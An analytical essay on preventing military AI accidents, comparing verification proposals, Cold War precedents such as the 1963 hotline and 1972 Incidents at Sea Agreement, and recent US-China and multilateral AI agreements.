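Researchers have proposed several ways to check military AI while revealing less. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concentrates on machines such as drones. Inspectors would examine only the subsystems that AI must not control, such as the one that fires the weapon. They could then take a digital fingerprint of the approved code, which would no longer match if anyone altered the code. They might also attach a sensor that detects unusual patterns in the radiation from the electronics when the code runs.

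Other proposals deal with the AI models themselves. Daley considers an agreement to declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Küsters and Conradie discuss publishing the results of adversarial tests and having an outside body audit a standard set of limits inside each system.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the firing subsystem | AI can't fire this drone | The owner may have other drones in hiding |
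| Fingerprint the code | Nobody has changed the approved software | Approved software can still make mistakes |
| Measure radiation from the electronics | Someone may have changed the software | Researchers still have to show that it is practical |
| Monitor large data centres | A state is training a large model | More efficient training can stay below the threshold |
| Publish adversarial tests | How a model behaved in the tests | The developer can stage the results |
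| Audit standard limits | The limits were present during the audit | The owner can disable them afterwards |

Monitoring data centres is among the most practical options for large general-purpose models, but it would miss many weapons, because the recognition software in an attack drone can be small enough to train on a modest number of chips.

Some researchers think politics is a bigger barrier than engineering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but says a lack of political will and the loss of privacy are likely to be large obstacles. This supports Danzig's claim, although the paper also says inspectors may struggle to look for weapons nobody has thought of yet.

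*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties could become no harder than those states managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly once they had the political will. Baker's optimism applies mainly to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips.

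Daley wants the inspected state to be able to see exactly what information inspectors collect and keep. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this could work against a hostile government. He also recommends joint technical tests before negotiators settle into fixed positions. A scientific group did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but that took two decades, and AI will not stay the same for that long.

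States don't always insist on verification. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), which considers such agreements fragile. Vaynman argues in a book that rivals sometimes use lightly monitored agreements as a hedge when political change, such as a new leader, makes the future uncertain. An unverified promise may be enough if breaking it would bring little advantage.

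### Is diplomacy really harder than engineering?

Armed forces can do much of what Danzig recommends without another state's cooperation. They can set expiry times, test displays on ordinary sailors and keep clerks who can run the supply system by hand. Küsters and Conradie argue that a force benefits from avoiding targeting errors whatever its enemies do, because errors waste resources and damage its credibility. If both states in the fielding game halved their chances of an accident for such reasons, they would halve the total risk without negotiating. A state can even act alone to reduce the danger of misreading a rival, if it can safely wait before retaliating.

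Rivals also share an interest in avoiding accidents. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler call military AI the "most tractable" of the AI issues between the United States and China, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. They suggest that the two governments discuss what would happen if one country's autonomous ship hit the other's, which could help each side tell an accident from a deliberate act.

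The fielding game shows why a shared interest may not be enough when safety requires both sides to slow down. A state gives up much less by explaining a collision, since that doesn't delay any weapon. The explanation still has to be believable, because a state that had attacked on purpose might also call it an accident. The state would be more convincing if it recalled its other ships than if it only telephoned, since a real attacker would be reluctant to recall them.

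Mistrust can spoil even these modest plans. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University, gives a Chinese view of the problem. The US government presents its restrictions on technology exports to China as a security measure, but in China they look like an attempt to hold the country back. Xiao calls this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She suggests that the two countries agree which subjects are too sensitive for cooperation, stop adding to that list, and begin with technical discussions of which risks matter most.

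Sceptics fear that an agreement will restrain only the side that keeps its word. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is reluctant to confront violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the fielding game, a state that kept the agreement while its rival cheated would get −5, and the rival would get 1. Stokes and Remler accept that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, but reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI and would be promoting responsible behaviour rather than limiting its own capabilities. That answer has weakened since June, when Trump ordered a review of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

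The sceptics' objection is strong against a promise to give up a useful weapon but much weaker against an agreement to report accidents. A state that reports honestly loses little if its rival stays silent, and its reports can leave out technical details that would help an enemy.

Making AI reliable may be harder than any of this diplomacy. Good relations did not prevent the deaths of the British crew that an American Patriot battery shot down in 2003, or of the sailors on the USS John S. McCain. Poor design, bad data or inadequate training caused most of the accidents that researchers know well, and a treaty with a rival would have done little to prevent them. Danzig's claim is more convincing for accidents that spread abroad or look like attacks, since testing at home cannot fix a rival's software or reassure its generals.

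A government also can't make a rival a reliable promise about its own weapon if it can't predict how the weapon will behave, even when the two governments trust each other. Fujimoto and Benz write that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation.

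## What have rival states agreed, and has it worked?

Governments can agree on what to do when a weapon goes wrong, even if they can't promise how it will behave. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the recent American and Chinese talks on AI as confidence-building measures, steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on such measures for decades, so there is some evidence of what makes them work.

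### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a settlement. Two days later he announced that he would withdraw the missiles, choosing to do so on Moscow radio partly because diplomatic messages were so slow.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link for emergencies. Their memorandum specified a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. It required each government to keep its end working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its leader, but it did not require either to send warnings or to be truthful in them.

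The hotline proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. American carrier aircraft took off towards the ship, which was near Soviet warships. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Nobody can show that the Soviets would otherwise have expected an attack.

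The hotline could not change a decision a government had already made. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the invasion continued.

The 1963 memorandum left each leader to decide what counted as an emergency. A 1971 agreement partly filled this gap by requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each side also had to give notice of missile launches that would cross its borders in the other's direction, and to keep improving its own safeguards against accidents. This agreement is the closest Cold War precedent for what Danzig wants rivals to do about new technology, because it covers each side's own accident prevention as well as communication between them.

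### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other. The American destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. A captain could easily have mistaken the collisions or the crash for an attack.

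The two navies agreed on rules in May 1972:

- A ship that shadows the other side's vessels must keep far enough away not to endanger them.
- Ships must stay out of the other side's formations.
- Crews must not simulate an attack by pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge.
- Ships manoeuvring near each other must signal what they intend to do.
- Each side must usually give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping or aircraft.

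Officers from the two navies also met every year to go through the incidents that had occurred.

In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement also held in October 1973, when the two navies had about 150 ships in the Mediterranean during an Arab-Israeli war and did not clash. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because relations between the two countries were improving when they signed, and that alone might have made captains more careful. In 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, and the agreement had no rules for submerged submarines. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

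The agreement succeeded largely because it regulated behaviour that the other side could see. A captain could tell from the bridge whether a Soviet destroyer was too close or had its guns trained on the ship, and could photograph it as evidence for the annual meeting. Neither navy had to inspect the other's equipment or learn how its crews made decisions. Rules about what a robot boat does near a foreign ship could work the same way, but a rule about how its software reaches a decision would raise the problem of inspecting code.

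### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

No US-China agreement on AI is as detailed as the 1972 rules. The first important one came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. In the American account quoted by Lonergan, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, even a single sentence was a diplomatic success because China had reportedly spent months resisting any nuclear arms talks.

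The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warnings and advice that reach the president beforehand, where AI is more likely to do harm. Neither government can check whether the other complies. The promise also required little of either government, since no nuclear state was publicly proposing to give the decision to a machine.

Some Chinese researchers want to build on it. In an essay in the Tsinghua University report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. Britain and France had already joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022, so Russia is the important one left to persuade. Sun also wants China and the United States to divide nuclear operations into steps and agree where AI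 would be unacceptable. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. On other military matters, he would rather deepen principles that both sides already accept than rush into technical cooperation.

### The channel for AI incidents

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks lapsed. In May 2026 Presidents Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States.

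At those talks, on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) recounts in *Bessent*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in only a few words. The table compares them and adds the two sides' accounts of a further meeting in Shenzhen in November.

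| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on establishing it |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans should be involved in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |

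The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI), a term researchers use more narrowly. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's published text did not use it. An official who takes "SI" to mean only the most advanced models might not report a fault in a drone's simple recognition software.

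An accident hotline needs someone to answer it and a rule for when to call, but neither government has published these details. In November Bessent described prompt warnings about serious incidents involving each country's models but gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Five days later, the same outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel may not have been fully agreed in September. A week after the two announcements, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026), an Axios interview with Bessent, still described it as something the United States would propose.

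Chinese commentators have identified the same gaps. In the post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster, wrote that the November talks had to settle which events count as a major risk, how soon a government must report them, what it must share, and what happens if it stays silent. The account's source on the Chinese negotiating side said the details were missing because there was too little time in September.

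The definition of a serious incident may be the hardest point to agree on. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that China does not want the United States alone to decide what counts as a serious threat to national security. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. China might therefore count an American chatbot spreading political criticism as a serious incident, while the United States surely would not.

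The choice of officials is odd too. Bessent runs the Treasury, and his counterpart in the September talks, Vice Premier He Lifeng, handles trade. It helps that they meet often and have their leaders' attention, but a naval officer would not normally contact the Treasury after learning that an uncrewed boat had rammed a Chinese frigate.

A separate military channel might be better suited to an accident with a military AI system. China's foreign ministry said in September that China and the US would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Unless officials connect the two channels, the staff of each might assume that the other is responsible for handling such an accident.

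Even a well-designed channel fails if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. China had suspended several military talks the previous August to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Such meetings are most useful when relations are bad, and Soviet and American naval officers mostly kept meeting at those times.

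### Would the channel have helped with the cargo ship?

One reported near miss shows what the channel might be for. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot during the Iran war to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found the intelligence unsound. Commanders called off the operation. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

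CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Bessent proposed the notification mechanism. The timing suggests a connection, but neither government has linked the two.

If the account is accurate, a human check worked because the senior analyst had enough time and authority to stop an operation already under way. The channel, as Bessent describes it, would not have helped before then, because a government can report its own accident only after discovering it. If the troops had boarded the ship, the United States could have used the channel to explain within minutes that it had acted on a false report, although China might not have believed it.

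A channel for reporting incidents would be more useful if governments could also use it to ask questions. If Chinese officials had noticed aircraft circling the ship, they could have asked why, and the question might have made somebody in the American command reread the report. The 1963 hotline allowed such questions because leaders could write whatever they liked, but a system designed only for reporting incidents might not.

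Governments also have reasons not to report near misses. Since nobody boarded the ship, the United States could reasonably argue that there was no incident to report. Reporting it would also have revealed to China that American forces had nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake, which gave American officials a strong reason to keep it quiet. Aviation solved a similar problem by protecting pilots who report mistakes, but there is no independent body to give governments such protection.

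### Trump and Xi on military decisions

Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, which would be unusual because it concerns systems not yet in use.

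It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' meeting, not a session of the dialogue. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still said the next round was due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December.

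The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then put it more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

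These versions would have very different effects. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid a missile-defence battery from firing in automatic mode, and might also cover a program that orders spare parts. A rule about "major" operations would not cover most drone strikes. Bessent did not define "major" or say what counts as human involvement.

China's account is different again, and does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described without wanting to publicise it, or Bessent may have reported a general remark as a more specific promise. A joint text would settle the matter, but the governments have not published one.

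Even the strictest version of the understanding would not have prevented the worst known failures. The strike on the Minab school would have complied with it, since commanders approved the target. Boarding the Chinese cargo ship would also have complied. The understanding may still have some value, because a future leader would find it awkward to abandon a public statement and because more exact talks could build on it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami.

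### The 2023 Political Declaration

Larger groups of states have written more about design and testing, but these groups leave out some of the main military powers. The American government launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

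The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers much more than a person approving an attack. States that endorse it say they will:

- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI
- give each system a clear, defined purpose and test it rigorously throughout its life
- train staff to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias
- build in safeguards that can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

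An armed force that did all this would be much safer than one that only required a person to press a button. But "rigorous" and "appropriate" have no numerical thresholds, and nobody checks whether states comply. The February 2023 version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped that provision.

The endorsing states made some use of the declaration by meeting in March 2024 and setting up working groups. Its prospects depend heavily on the United States, which wrote it, and the Pentagon's recent cuts to its test office are hard to reconcile with the declaration's promise of rigorous testing.

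### The summits on responsible military AI

Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes declining support across three international summits on military AI. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 states, including the United States, supported a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the "Pathways to Action". The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign.

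The A Coruña text was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice. It drew on a 2025 report by an expert commission, which wanted human responsibility at every stage from design and testing to use, and a ban on AI authorising a nuclear strike. Support fell as the texts became more practical. This may be partly because a state can sign a general principle without altering any weapons programme, while practical rules are more likely to restrict what it does. The change of American government may also have contributed.

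At the summit, China's delegate, Li Chijiang, said that weapons should always remain under human control and urged states to give up the pursuit of absolute military advantage. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang's explanation of why China still refused to sign. Jin thinks China found "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would preserve Western countries' lead, and wanted freedom to develop its own systems, since it is catching up quickly. Jin thinks the United States wanted to protect its lead and write rules with its allies instead. A Chinese state newspaper is not a neutral source on American motives, but Jin's account of both countries is plausible and fits the fielding game, in which each state prefers to avoid restrictions on itself.

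Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by Hiebert, warned that international talks could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" while armed forces quickly adopt AI. A declaration signed by states with few AI weapons may help shape opinion, but it won't make American or Chinese weapons any safer for now.

### What the Geneva conference decided

The longest-running talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines. States have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal that nearly everyone supports.

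The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, so its votes give a better idea of states' opinions than talks that require it, though the votes are not binding. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with the United States in favour and Russia against. When a similar resolution came up in committee in November 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

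Jurist reports that the Geneva treaty's members failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty at their review conference in November 2026. Instead they told a group of government experts to "elaborate an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The group must draft provisions, not just discuss them, and recommend what legal form they should take.

The mandate leaves the most important decisions open. States will decide only after the drafting whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. They have not settled how much human control the instrument should require, or whether it should include the rules on target review and reliability that American and Russian diplomats reportedly cut in September. Any state can still block the final text. Even a strong text might not cover decision-support systems, which appear to fall outside the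 group's working definition.

The participants wanted very different outcomes:

| Participant | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms instead of treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Reliance on existing law, with weight given to states' defence interests |
| China | By its long-standing position, a ban on a narrow class of weapons |
| Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol under the Geneva treaty |
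| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | Prohibitions without further delay, especially on weapons that target people |
| Red Cross | An immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules |

China's position is less strict than it sounds, because it can support a ban on the autonomous weapons it calls "unacceptable" without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it described these weapons as having five features together: they are lethal, they operate without any human intervention, nobody can stop them once started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside that description.

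European states disagreed more about how much compromise to accept than about the aim. Three of the seven countries that led the campaign for a binding protocol are European. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" because the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty impossible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted.

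The Swiss defence is reasonable, since a text that states have already drafted is easier to adopt if governments change. The same forum produced a binding ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, which the United States, Russia and China joined. But those lasers were of limited military value and none of the three depended on them, whereas all three now expect autonomous weapons to be important.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and write one without the states that object. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support negotiating a binding instrument or are open to it. Campaigners did something similar with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and most countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to withdraw from the ban because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia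 still used. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty that excluded the main military powers would face the same pressure to withdraw in a crisis.

### Four tests

An agreement is more likely to prevent or contain an accident if it is specific, others can check compliance, it includes the main military powers, and people use it. The two Cold War measures meet all four conditions, but none of the AI measures does yet.

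| Measure | Specific? | Can others check it? | Main powers included? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Yes | Yes, by testing the line | United States and Soviet Union | Yes, in several crises |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yes | Yes, by watching ships | United States and Soviet Union | Yes, routinely |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Partly | No | United States only | Working groups have met |
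| 2024 Biden–Xi statement | Only on the final nuclear decision | No | United States and China | Nothing public |
| February 2026 A Coruña declaration | Partly | No | None of the three | Too early to tell |
| September 2026 incident channel | Not yet | Partly, once it opens | United States and China | No known case |
| November 2026 Trump–Xi understanding | No | No | United States and China, by the American account | Nothing public |
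| November 2026 Geneva mandate | On the timetable, but not the rules | Only whether the group produces a text | United States, Russia and China | Work starts in 2027 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI measures, because the hotline had no demonstrated successes in its first months either. But the hotline's founding memorandum already specified the cable's route and who had to deliver the messages. Two months after the incident channel was announced, no such arrangements had been published for it.

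Human control is the most common promise in these texts. It is the only commitment in the 2024 statement and in the 2026 understanding as Bessent describes it, and the argument in Geneva centres on it. Only the Political Declaration and the A Coruña text directly address design and testing, and neither China nor Russia supports them. Washington and Beijing have both accepted only one measure aimed at accidents, the incident channel. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a useful addition if the talks happen.

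Leaders probably favour human control because it is popular and requires little of them. Each side's armed forces can say that they already practise it, and the other side can't prove otherwise. Breaches would be easier to see if the promise were to test every system in a certain way, or to report each serious failure within an hour.

The United States and China could start with a narrower agreement modelled on the 1972 rules. Their navies already have a forum for discussing dangerous encounters and a 2014 memorandum on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. They could add rules requiring a robot vessel to keep a set distance from the other side's ships, signal visibly that it is uncrewed, and stop or turn away if it loses contact with its operators. They could also name the duty officer on each side who must explain a collision. Crews on nearby ships could check most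 of this by watching the vessel, without access to its software.
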